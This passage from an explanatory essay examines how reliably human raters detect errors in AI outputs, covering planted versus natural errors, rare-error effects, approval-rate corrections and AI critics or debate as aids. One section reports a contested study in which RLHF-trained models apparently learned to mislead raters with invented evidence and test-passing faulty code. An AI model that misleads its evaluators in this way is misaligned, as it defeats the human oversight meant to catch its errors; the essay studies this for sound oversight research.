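The most direct test would plant the same error in short and long versions of one procedure, and in sparse and dense versions. No published experiment seems to have done this with AI-written procedures. The closest study on length is *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 professionals judged GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a critical thinking test. Eight answers were correct. The researchers planted an error in the conclusion of each of the other seven and left the reasoning before it intact.

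| Length of answer | Wrong answers judged correctly | 95% interval | Correct answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13% to 42% | 72% |
| Medium | 54% | 36% to 71% | 81% |
| Long | 31% | 17% to 49% | 80% |

These estimates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about −0.1 for short answers, 1.0 for medium ones and 0.3 for long ones. On the face of it, people could tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well only at medium length.

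However, the researchers did not assign the lengths. They sorted GPT-5's answers into three groups by word count, and because only seven answers were wrong, each group had just two or three wrong answers on average. If one of the questions in the medium-length group was easy, that could explain much of the result. The answers also ranged from only 42 to 150 words, so even the "long" ones were short. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that shorter is always better, but it can't show what happens when a procedure runs to several pages.

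Code review provides a little more evidence. According to di Biase and colleagues, a 2019 study by Baum and colleagues found that reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on longer, more complex ones. Because length and complexity increased together, that comparison can't separate their effects. The maths solutions from OpenAI's model have the same problem. They grew longer and harder to judge as OpenAI trained the model only for correct answers, but they also became less intelligible.

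The evidence that raters miss more errors in long, dense outputs is mostly indirect. Detection has to fall, as a matter of arithmetic, when checking time is fixed and the number of equally likely places for an error grows. How much it falls in practice, and how much of the fall comes from memory, tone or tiredness, is still unknown.

An experimenter could plant the salt error in the four versions of the recipe described earlier, which have either 500 or 1,000 words and either 40 or 80 details. Each version would need its own error-free control, since false alarms should change with the number of details. Some raters would get the same time for every version, and others would get more time for the longer and denser ones. If the extra time restored the detection rate, the main cause of the missed errors would be too little time to check. Otherwise, memory, surface cues or tiredness would be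 more likely explanations.

### When detail helps

A text with too little detail can also be hard to check. "Add some salt" is almost too vague to be wrong, unlike "add 17 g of salt". In the discount bug from the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, a comment above the code specified a 10% discount for customers at levels 2 to 4, but the code started the discount at level 3. Without the comment, a reviewer could not have known that level 2 should get a discount.

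When answers included an explanation, Friedman and colleagues' participants had a similar opportunity to catch the error. The error was planted only in the conclusion, so a careful reader could notice that the conclusion didn't follow from the reasoning. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". If the answer had been only a yes or no, that participant would have had no reasoning to compare it with.

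Detail helps most when it gives the rater a second way to notice the same error. In the earlier example of a procedure with 40 details, a rater with time to check ten had a 20% chance of catching the error. If two of the details would each reveal it, the chance rises to about 36%. In the bread recipe, a correct ingredients list would provide a second way to notice the mistake. So would a note that the salt should be 2% of the flour weight, if the rater did the calculation. If the mistake were repeated consistently throughout the recipe, the text would be just as detailed, but none of the details would contradict the error.

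## Whether catching planted errors shows that real ones would be caught

Suppose raters catch 12 of 20 errors planted in bread recipes. Their employer mostly wants to know how they would do with the mistakes the AI makes by itself. Applying the result to natural errors takes an argument with three premises:

1. The planted errors are valid.
2. Raters behave in the experiment as they do in ordinary work.
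3. Planted errors are, on average, as hard to notice as natural ones.

If all three premises are true, raters would catch about 60% of natural errors, though the margin of error is wide with only 20 errors. If one is false, the detection rate can still be useful, as long as it is clear whether the false premise makes the rate too high or too low.

The easiest premise to check is that the planted errors are actually errors, because experts can read them. Any that are not errors but remain in the set make raters look worse at catching errors than they are, especially if the set was chosen for difficulty.

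### When errors are rare

Experimenters often plant an error in half of the procedures, but at work perhaps one procedure in 50 has a serious mistake. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching pictures for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. Cutting the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The paper also lists later experiments that found the same effect with baggage X-rays, mammograms and road hazards.

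A study of radiologists by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe comes closest to comparing a test with ordinary work. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that the radiologists missed 30% of cancers in their clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a test session where cancers were common. A hospital that relied on the test session would have expected less than half the misses that occurred in the clinic. Cancers are rarer in the clinic, but that may not account for the whole difference, since the two settings differ in other ways too.

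Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people mainly raised their criterion, meaning they demanded more evidence before reporting a target. The average shift was 1.8 times the typical spread between people. Sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that some weaker results went unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller. Professionals were not measurably less affected than novices.

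To see what a higher criterion could do to a detection rate, take Ruth, the imaginary rater who caught 60% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the radiologists were equally sensitive in both settings, their criterion was higher in the clinic by

z(0.88) − z(0.70) = 0.65

The same rise would cut Ruth's detection rate from 60% to 35% and her false-alarm rate from 20% to 7%. A majority vote would then lower detection instead of raising it. Three independent raters who each catch 60% of errors catch 65% by majority, but three who each catch 35% catch only 28%. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues found this pattern in data from students who looked for cancerous blood cells. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51% of those cells on average, and majority votes did worse as the number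 of voters grew.

Raters of written procedures may not respond as strongly. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right. In some experiments without such feedback, rarity did not raise the criterion. In some sorting tasks, rarity lowered the criterion because people widened their idea of the target as clear examples became scarce. A rater who hardly ever sees a serious mistake might similarly start objecting to 11 g of salt. People who use AI-written recipes get some feedback when they eat the bread, but paid raters often get none.

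The effect also did not appear in one medical-image experiment, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even among novices, possibly because the task was too easy. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, a short, varied experiment could overstate detection even if it kept errors rare, because raters would have little time to get bored.

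All of these experiments used pictures, and a reader who has to follow 12 steps in order may behave differently. Still, the radiologists' results are a good reason to think that a detection rate measured on a set where half the items contain errors is probably too high for work in which errors are rare.

One kind of error can also be rare even when errors in general are common. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* used data from millions of searches in a game where players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared in less than 0.15% of searches. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare items were different objects and may have been harder to see, so rarity may not explain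 the whole gap. But if an AI often gets quantities wrong and very rarely leaves out a step, its raters could similarly miss the missing steps.

The obvious solution is to keep planted errors as rare as natural ones, but this takes a lot of rater time. At one error in 50 procedures, an experimenter needs 1,000 procedures to include 20 planted errors. If each procedure takes ten minutes to read, every rater must read for 167 hours.

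### How testing changes the raters

Adding planted errors to ordinary work makes errors more common, which can change the behaviour being measured. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people who classified images of blood cells for prize money on a commercial platform. A third of the images had known answers, and people got immediate feedback on those. The other images came without feedback, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the images with feedback were cancerous too, people missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback. When half of the images with feedback were cancerous, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms. The images without feedback were the same in both conditions, so the extra cancers in the images with feedback had changed how people judged them.

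The change may not extend to every kind of error. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a rare T or a rare O among similar shapes. The researchers mixed in extra trials that always had a target and gave feedback. When all the extra trials contained a T, students got better at finding the T in the ordinary trials but no better at finding the O. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had met most often in the extra trials, which may explain the difference.

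A rater who checks recipes and keeps encountering planted errors in the amount of salt may learn to check the salt. The detection rate for salt errors would then rise, but it would be weak evidence that the rater also catches missing steps. Experimenters can reduce this risk by planting many kinds of error and giving raters no feedback until the end.

Raters who know they are being watched may also try harder. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which recording people on video improved their detection overall but did not change the effect of rarity. A laboratory test with many errors and an observer could therefore overstate detection for two separate reasons.

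Having more at stake may not make people more careful. The radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, where they had real patients, and the bonus that Beck and colleagues offered for accuracy made no clear difference. Stakes may still matter in some jobs, since a baker who approves a bad recipe will disappoint customers and a study participant loses nothing. On balance, if the behaviour premise fails, tests with planted errors seem more likely to overstate than understate how many real errors raters would catch.

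### Planted and natural bugs at OpenAI

The premise about difficulty is harder to test because it requires natural errors for comparison, and the easiest ones to collect are those somebody has already noticed. This problem affected an experiment at OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to criticise code written by ChatGPT, and tested it on two sets of bugs.

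For the first set, contractors added subtle bugs by hand to code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had found it in a review and checked that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not enforce this last rule strictly. The second set contained natural bugs in answers that a rater had already marked down for a clear problem.

The planted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural ones and more severe on average, but both sets were selected in ways that favour this result. Planted bugs were included only if a critic missed them, and natural bugs only if a person had already caught them. The comparison therefore left out natural bugs that every rater missed, which are the ones an employer most needs to know about. So the result does not establish that a detection rate for planted bugs understates how well people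 catch natural ones.

McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors that raters had missed. They ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. Where the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

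This suggests that readers miss a fair number of natural errors on an ordinary reading but see them once somebody points them out. The 24% is not a detection rate, because it covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and critics sometimes invent bugs, which could persuade a contractor that a good answer is bad. Contractors also agreed with one another less when comparing critiques of unaltered answers than critiques of answers with a planted bug, so there may be no settled list of natural errors to score raters against.

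McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their planted bugs were quite different from the model's natural errors. They suggest training models to insert more typical bugs.

Some natural errors are easy to catch. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, programmers rejected 92% of the GPT-4 explanations that reached a wrong conclusion, and nobody had planted those errors. Whether natural errors are harder to catch than planted ones depends on the AI, the task and how the experimenter chose the planted errors.

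### Imitating natural errors

An experimenter could study the mistakes an AI makes and plant similar ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, did this to train small models to correct themselves. They examined the errors that models made in four-digit multiplication, wrote a program to produce similar ones, and trained models to announce and correct them.

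The program's errors resembled natural ones very closely. For Google's Gemma 3, 99% of a sample of natural errors appeared, digit for digit, among 10,000 errors from the program. Yet after training, the model recognised 83% of the program's errors and only 20% of the natural ones. On small Sudoku puzzles, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 recognised 94% of the synthetic errors and 8% of the natural ones. Qwen's gap was smaller in multiplication, where it recognised 100% of the synthetic errors and 78% of the natural ones.

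Wu and colleagues conclude that the context of an error matters as well as its form. The program placed errors at random, while natural errors occur where the model is prone to go wrong, and it may be equally prone to accept the wrong result there. Human raters didn't write the solution, so they don't have this reason for missing its mistakes, and the drop from 83% to 20% can't be applied to them.

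People and AI systems can still find the same things difficult, as CORA and the physicians who tested it did. Planting errors tends to leave out such cases, because the experimenter has to start with a procedure known to be correct. If the AI gets most of those procedures right and experts can easily verify them, raters will probably be better at catching errors in them than in the procedures where the AI fails by itself.

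Errors can also look convincing individually but be unrealistic as a set. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged 401 faulty programs without knowing whether a student or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had written them. They rated Claude's errors more plausible on average than the students' real ones (4.27 versus 3.78 on a scale of 1 to 5) and attributed 83.7% of Claude's programs to students.

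The higher score doesn't show that Claude's errors were harder to notice, because annotators rated how well an error reflected a genuine beginner's misconception. That favoured programs with one clean, recognisable mistake, which Claude had instructions to write, while students often made several mistakes at once or chose a method that could never have worked. The 83.7% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the annotators attributed the students' own programs to students. A rate of 84% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart, whereas 100% would mean they could to some extent.

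The mix of errors differed more clearly (the published figures for Claude add up to only 98.8%):

| Kind of error | Students | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition, such as "or" in place of "and" | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Off by one, or wrong at the edges of a range | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstanding of the problem | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Other named kinds | 20.1% | 6.6% |
| No single kind, including several mistakes at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

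A difference like this can distort a detection rate even if raters find each kind of planted error exactly as hard to catch as its natural counterpart. If raters caught 80% of errors in the first two rows and 40% of all others, they would catch 67% of Claude's errors but only 55% of the students'. Experimenters who know how often each kind of error occurs naturally can correct for this by weighting the detection rate for each kind by that frequency. The natural errors here came from students, and an AI's errors would have a different mix again.

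### Errors that remain after training for approval

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on raters' judgements by rewarding answers like those that raters approved. This training tends to remove the natural errors that raters notice and keep the ones they don't, whereas planted errors haven't been filtered in this way.

The effect on detection could be large even if nothing else changed. An AI might make 100 errors, 50 easy to catch and 50 hard. Raters catch 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. If training removes exactly the errors that raters catch, five easy errors and 35 hard ones remain. Equally skilled raters would catch about 15 of those 40, or 38%. The AI has improved, since raters now miss 25 errors instead of 40, but anyone still relying on the 60% figure would overestimate the share of errors that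 raters catch.

A model might also learn to make its wrong answers more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested small open models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The table shows how often they did not accept a wrong answer, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

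| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted human judgements of such answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Training barely improved the models at the tasks. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. Participants spent about as much time on the trained models' answers as on the others, so carelessness doesn't explain the fall in their accuracy.

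Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and object only to this demonstration of it.

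The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect, or one this large. It still shows that similar people, given the same questions and time limits, can catch 59% of one model's wrong answers and 35% of another's. A detection rate measured with one model's errors may therefore not hold for another's, whatever caused the difference.

Wen and colleagues also tested an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the models from Wen and colleagues' own experiment. The criticism of how those models were trained applies here too, but a detector tested only on deliberate flaws still needs a separate test on unintended ones.

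### Estimating how many errors raters missed

The difficulty premise matters most when somebody uses planted errors to estimate how many natural errors are left, as software engineers did with error seeding. Suppose raters check a collection of AI-written recipes that contains 20 planted errors. They catch 12 of these and also find nine natural errors. If they catch both sorts equally often, the nine are 60% of the natural errors, so the total is

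9 ÷ (12/20) = 15

and the raters missed six. If they catch natural errors only half as often as planted ones, the nine are 30% of the total. There are then 30 natural errors, and the raters missed 21.

| Natural errors caught, compared with planted ones | Share of natural errors caught | Total natural errors | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One and a half times as often | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| Equally often | 60% | 15 | 6 |
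| Three-quarters as often | 45% | 20 | 11 |
| Half as often | 30% | 30 | 21 |

Every row fits the same observations, 12 planted errors and nine natural ones, so collecting more data of this kind would not show which row is right. The formula is least informative when raters find no natural errors, because it then gives a total of zero in every row, whether the recipes are perfect or their mistakes are too subtle for these raters to catch.

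Some of the nine natural errors may be false alarms, so they also need checking. If an expert rejects three, the estimate in the "equally often" row falls to ten errors in total, with four missed.

To learn which row applies, the experimenter has to find natural errors without relying on the raters. Experts could check every step in a sample of the recipes, and the experimenter could count how many of the natural errors the raters had caught. Planting errors was supposed to avoid this expense, but the sample doesn't have to be very large. If experts found 30 natural errors and raters had caught nine of them, the detection rate for natural errors would probably be between 17% and 48%. That range is wide, but it would suggest that the estimate of six missed errors is too low.

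### Upper bounds, lower bounds and comparisons

Even without that check, a detection rate can set a limit on how well raters would do with natural errors. Which limit it sets depends on the raters' alertness and on the difficulty of the planted errors:

| | Planted errors no harder than natural ones | Planted errors at least as hard as natural ones |
|---|---|---|
| Raters more alert than at work | Upper bound | Neither |
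| Raters as alert as at work | Upper bound | Lower bound |

If raters are warned to look for planted errors and find 60% of the ordinary-looking ones, they will probably find no more than 60% of equally hard natural errors without a warning. The score is an upper bound only if the experimenter first removes invalid errors, which lower it and could put it below the true rate. Strict marking can also lower the score too far, as it may have done in ProtocolQA.

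A lower bound is harder to obtain, because the planted errors must be at least as subtle as the natural ones and the raters must not be trying harder than usual. OpenAI's planted bugs were harder to find than the natural bugs that raters had already caught, so the detection rate for the planted bugs would probably be a lower bound for natural bugs like those. It would not be a lower bound for the natural bugs that raters had missed.

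Many experiments fall under "neither" because they give unusually subtle errors to unusually alert people. The subtlety lowers the catch rate and the alertness raises it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Such experiments can still compare raters who see the same errors under the same conditions. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This doesn't show how often radiologists catch an AI's natural errors, but the experienced group would probably do better on those too. Airport screening offers some support for this inference, since screeners' scores on projected images predicted how well they caught people carrying real prohibited items.

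A comparison can also mislead if the planted errors differ in kind from the ones the AI makes. An accountant may outscore a baker at finding arithmetic errors planted in recipes. But if the AI's arithmetic is reliable and its real errors come from misunderstanding how dough behaves, the employer should hire the baker.

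## Using the measured detection rate and raising it

If raters approve 75% of an AI's recipes, the share that are correct will be 75% only by luck, because raters approve some flawed recipes and reject some correct ones. An employer can correct the figure using the detection rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F, both measured in a test with planted errors and clean controls. The same two rates help the employer choose raters and decide which errors need another kind of check.

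### Correcting the approval rate

Let A be the share of recipes that raters approve and t the share that are truly correct. Raters approve a correct recipe unless they raise a false alarm, so they approve 1 − F of the correct ones. They approve a flawed recipe when they miss the error, so they approve 1 − H of the flawed ones. Together these make up all the approvals:

A = t(1 − F) + (1 − t)(1 − H)

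The right-hand side equals (1 − H) + t(H − F), which gives

t = (A − (1 − H)) ÷ (H − F)

If A is 0.75, H is 0.6 and F is 0.1, then t is 0.35 ÷ 0.5, or 70%. The other 30% of recipes are flawed, and raters approve 40% of those, which is 12% of all recipes. So 12 of every 75 approved recipes, or 16%, are flawed.

The formula comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and derived the correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI systems that grade other AI systems. The formula works equally well for human raters, but the result depends heavily on the detection rate. Throughout this table, raters approve 75% of recipes and the false-alarm rate is 10%.

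| Detection rate | Recipes that are truly correct | Approved recipes that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 6% |
| 60% | 70% | 16% |
| 50% | 63% | 25% |
| 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 30% | 25% | 70% |

Suppose raters catch 60% of planted errors but only 40% of the AI's natural ones. The employer will calculate that about one approved recipe in six is flawed, when two in five actually are. The formula is also more sensitive to errors in H when raters are poor. An error of one percentage point in H changes t by (1 − t) ÷ (H − F) points, which is 0.6 points when H is 60% and 1.7 points when H is 40%.

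Both rates can change between the test and ordinary work. Ruth, the imaginary rater from earlier sections, had an H of 60% and an F of 20% in the test, but these fell to 35% and 7% once errors became rare and she needed more evidence to object. If she approves 80% of the recipes at work, her test rates imply that every recipe is correct, while her rates at work imply that only about half are.

Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer, which is a useful sign that raters behave differently at work than in the test. With an H of 60% and an F of 10%, an approval rate of 95% implies that 110% of the recipes are correct. Raters who wrongly rejected a tenth of the correct recipes could not approve 95% of the total, so they must be raising fewer false alarms at work than in the test, and they are probably catching fewer errors too. The results of a checker that never reports an error can't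 be used to estimate the error rate either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that reported no errors in a batch of another AI's work, and concludes that nobody could set any limit on the true error rate without human data.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the margin of error. If the employer measured H on 100 flawed recipes, F on 100 clean ones and A on 1,000 recipes at work, the 95% interval around the 70% would run from about 59% to 83%. Even if raters judged an unlimited number of recipes at work, the interval would narrow only to about 61% to 81%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the test. In this example, F adds more uncertainty than H because most of the recipes are correct. For a test of 200 recipes, the best split under the formula is roughly 80 flawed recipes and 120 clean controls. These calculations do not account for planted errors being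 easier to catch than natural ones.

Reusing H and F for a different AI carries a similar risk. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, H − F was 0.38 on answers from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Google's Gemma 3. Applying one model's rates to both could lead someone to conclude confidently that the worse model was better. People may also find one AI's errors easier to spot than another's, so an employer who switches AIs should measure the rates again.

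### Choosing raters and weighting their verdicts

A rater's H and F determine how much each verdict changes the odds that a recipe is flawed. An objection multiplies the odds by H ÷ F, and an approval multiplies them by (1 − H) ÷ (1 − F). Suppose one recipe in ten is flawed, so the odds are 1 to 9. Ruth's objection triples the odds, so a recipe she rejects has a 25% chance of being flawed. Omar, who had an H of 80% and an F of 40%, objects more freely, and his objection only doubles the odds. If both object, the chance is 40%. If Ruth objects and Omar approves, the chance is 10% again, because his approval divides the odds by three.

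This arithmetic assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, which is rarely quite true. There is still fairly good evidence that combining verdicts helps. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, individual raters judged the accuracy of AI-written sentences correctly 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five raters was right 80.6% of the time. Litvak's AI reviewers also missed different errors. The best of them caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and all of them together caught 93, though pooling every reviewer's comments also pools their false alarms.

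A short test makes it hard to identify the best raters. If 50 raters all have a true detection rate of 60% and each sees ten planted errors, about two will catch nine or ten by luck. An employer who keeps only the top scorers should retest them on new errors before relying on their scores. Selecting on the detection rate alone would also favour raters like Omar, who simply object more often.

The employer should also calculate H for each kind of error. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most misspelled figures but under a third of those that broke a definition, so their approval was decent evidence against copying slips but weak evidence against misapplied rules. If raters reject recipes with a missing step no more often than clean ones, H equals F for that kind of error, and their approval carries no information about missing steps. Adding similar raters won't change that, and a checklist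 of the steps every bread recipe needs would help more.

An AI reviewer won't necessarily catch the errors that human raters miss, because it also misses some kinds of error. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, the better of two models found about 70% of planted statistical errors, but neither model found any case in which the text reversed a trend. Telling the models to verify the paper instead of just reviewing it raised their overall detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%.

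### Critiques written by a model

If raters miss too many errors, an employer can give them help, such as criticisms written by a language model. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using models now several generations old. People read a summary of some aspect of a long passage, such as a story's setting, and wrote down every flaw they could find. Some also saw eight of the model's criticisms and could adopt any they agreed with. Those who saw the criticisms reported about 50% more flaws than those who didn't, and took only slightly longer.

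To check whether people adopted bad criticisms along with good ones, the researchers included summaries in which human writers had deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to detect. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The true gain could be anywhere from about 4 to 32 percentage points. The writers of these summaries considered 71% of the objections valid when readers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra objections were about as sound as the rest. However, many of the additional flaws readers found with help were minor, and the share of valid objections doesn't show how often the help led people to reject a flawless summary.

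Newer critics are far more capable, but they also make both kinds of mistake. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60% of the 90 mistakes planted in AI research papers. In 60 unaltered papers, it reported 316 mistakes, and researchers confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. A rater who accepted all its criticisms would be wrong about one time in six.

Asking a critic for more detail may increase its false alarms. Jin and Chen found earlier that language models rejected many more correct programs when asked to explain and fix the code as well as judge it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six models and found a smaller effect. The models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original results. Some of these rejections were probably justified, because 79 programs that had passed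 a check of their labels turned out to have defects. When the models rightly rejected a program with a planted bug, 99.5% of their explanations identified the bug, according to AI judges. A critic can therefore be very good at identifying real errors and still mislead raters about correct work, as OpenAI's later critics also did when they invented bugs.

### When the help is wrong

The 80 crowdworkers in Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, decided whether difficult claims were true. With nothing but the claim to go on, they were right 59% of the time. Reading ChatGPT's explanation of whether the claim was true raised this to 74%, and reading passages from Wikipedia raised it to 73%. The averages hide a large difference between the claims that ChatGPT judged correctly and those it got wrong:

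| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments from ChatGPT for both answers | 73% | 56% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanation did worse than chance when ChatGPT was wrong. Compared with the Wikipedia passages, explanations raised accuracy by 8 percentage points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong, so they improve accuracy overall only if ChatGPT is right more than about 70% of the time. It was right on 78% of the claims, which is why accuracy was nearly the same with either kind of help. People took about one minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half with the passages.

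Current models are right much more often, so the average benefit should be larger now. But raters are there to catch the remaining errors, and the explanations did harm in those cases. Giving people arguments for both answers removed the harm but also much of the benefit, since they could no longer just accept ChatGPT's verdict when it was correct. The figures for wrong explanations are approximate because they come from only about 44 claims and 16 people per group.

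Jain and colleagues found a kind of help that avoided this trade-off, at least for a while. They built an AI fact-checker that was more accurate than people overall but less accurate on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. They gave people those sentences with different parts of the AI's output. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw only its search results and quotations from sources were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong.

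*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion for defects in video games. When testers received an accurate description of a scene with a wrong verdict on whether it had a defect, they were right 51.7% of the time, compared with 37.0% for testers who worked alone. Presumably they used the description and discounted the verdict. For the salt error, showing raters a page about baker's percentages would probably be safer than showing them an AI's opinion of step 2.

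### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. This more hopeful result suggested that people could draw out what the model knew and notice its mistakes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the conversations and found a less impressive explanation for part of the result. People may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On factual questions, they sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and were most accurate when they sent none.

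That strategy can work well without any checking. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a person who knows 40 of the answers and guesses the rest would score 55 on average. Suppose a model gets 70% right on questions of every kind. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, the team would score 82. The advantage disappears if the model also knows those 40 answers, because it would then score 82 alone. The message counts are only weak evidence for this explanation, though, since harder questions also lead to longer conversations. On another set of questions, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, the number of messages made no difference.

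Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. In the preliminary one, 192 people talked with a language model that was right 75% of the time on its own. They scored 69%, lower than if they had always given the model's answer. People who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers scored 73%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, also reports that these arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

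In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave their own estimate, read an answer by GPT-4 that they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched it online, spending about 20 minutes per question. Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. They scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. GPT-4's answers were 75% correct, so neither group did better than they would have by accepting every answer.

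After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their comments suggest this was because many had looked for evidence against the answer, found none, and concluded that it must be right. The same could happen with the bread recipe. A rater who looks up how much salt bread needs will read "2%", see 2% in step 2 and feel reassured, although the recipe takes 2% of the wrong total.

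Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The difficulty of the research could also explain it, and their experiment can't separate the two because everyone who researched the questions had already seen GPT-4's answer. When an AI is usually right, it is reasonable to become somewhat more confident after looking for contradictions and finding none. The guidance was poor too, as experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggested research questions were likely to help somebody discover its mistakes. The experiment does show that time, internet access and a warning are not enough when raters lack the background to recognise a relevant fact.

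Two AI advisers who disagree may improve people's judgements more than a single adviser does. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 participants to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after talking with AI advisers. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two opposed advisers and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. When a single adviser argued against a correct judgement, people kept it only 49% of the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no clear difference.

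Both teams had the single adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time, making it much less reliable than an ordinary AI. The results for arguments on both sides suggest that debate has less of an advantage over an adviser that is usually right. Jain and colleagues also showed raters two opposed arguments on their difficult sentences and saw no improvement. Carro and colleagues got their highest accuracy by combining debate with a weighted vote, which raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%. People judging alone gained almost as much, so most of the groups' gain may have come from the debate.

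### Checking by steps and dividing the text

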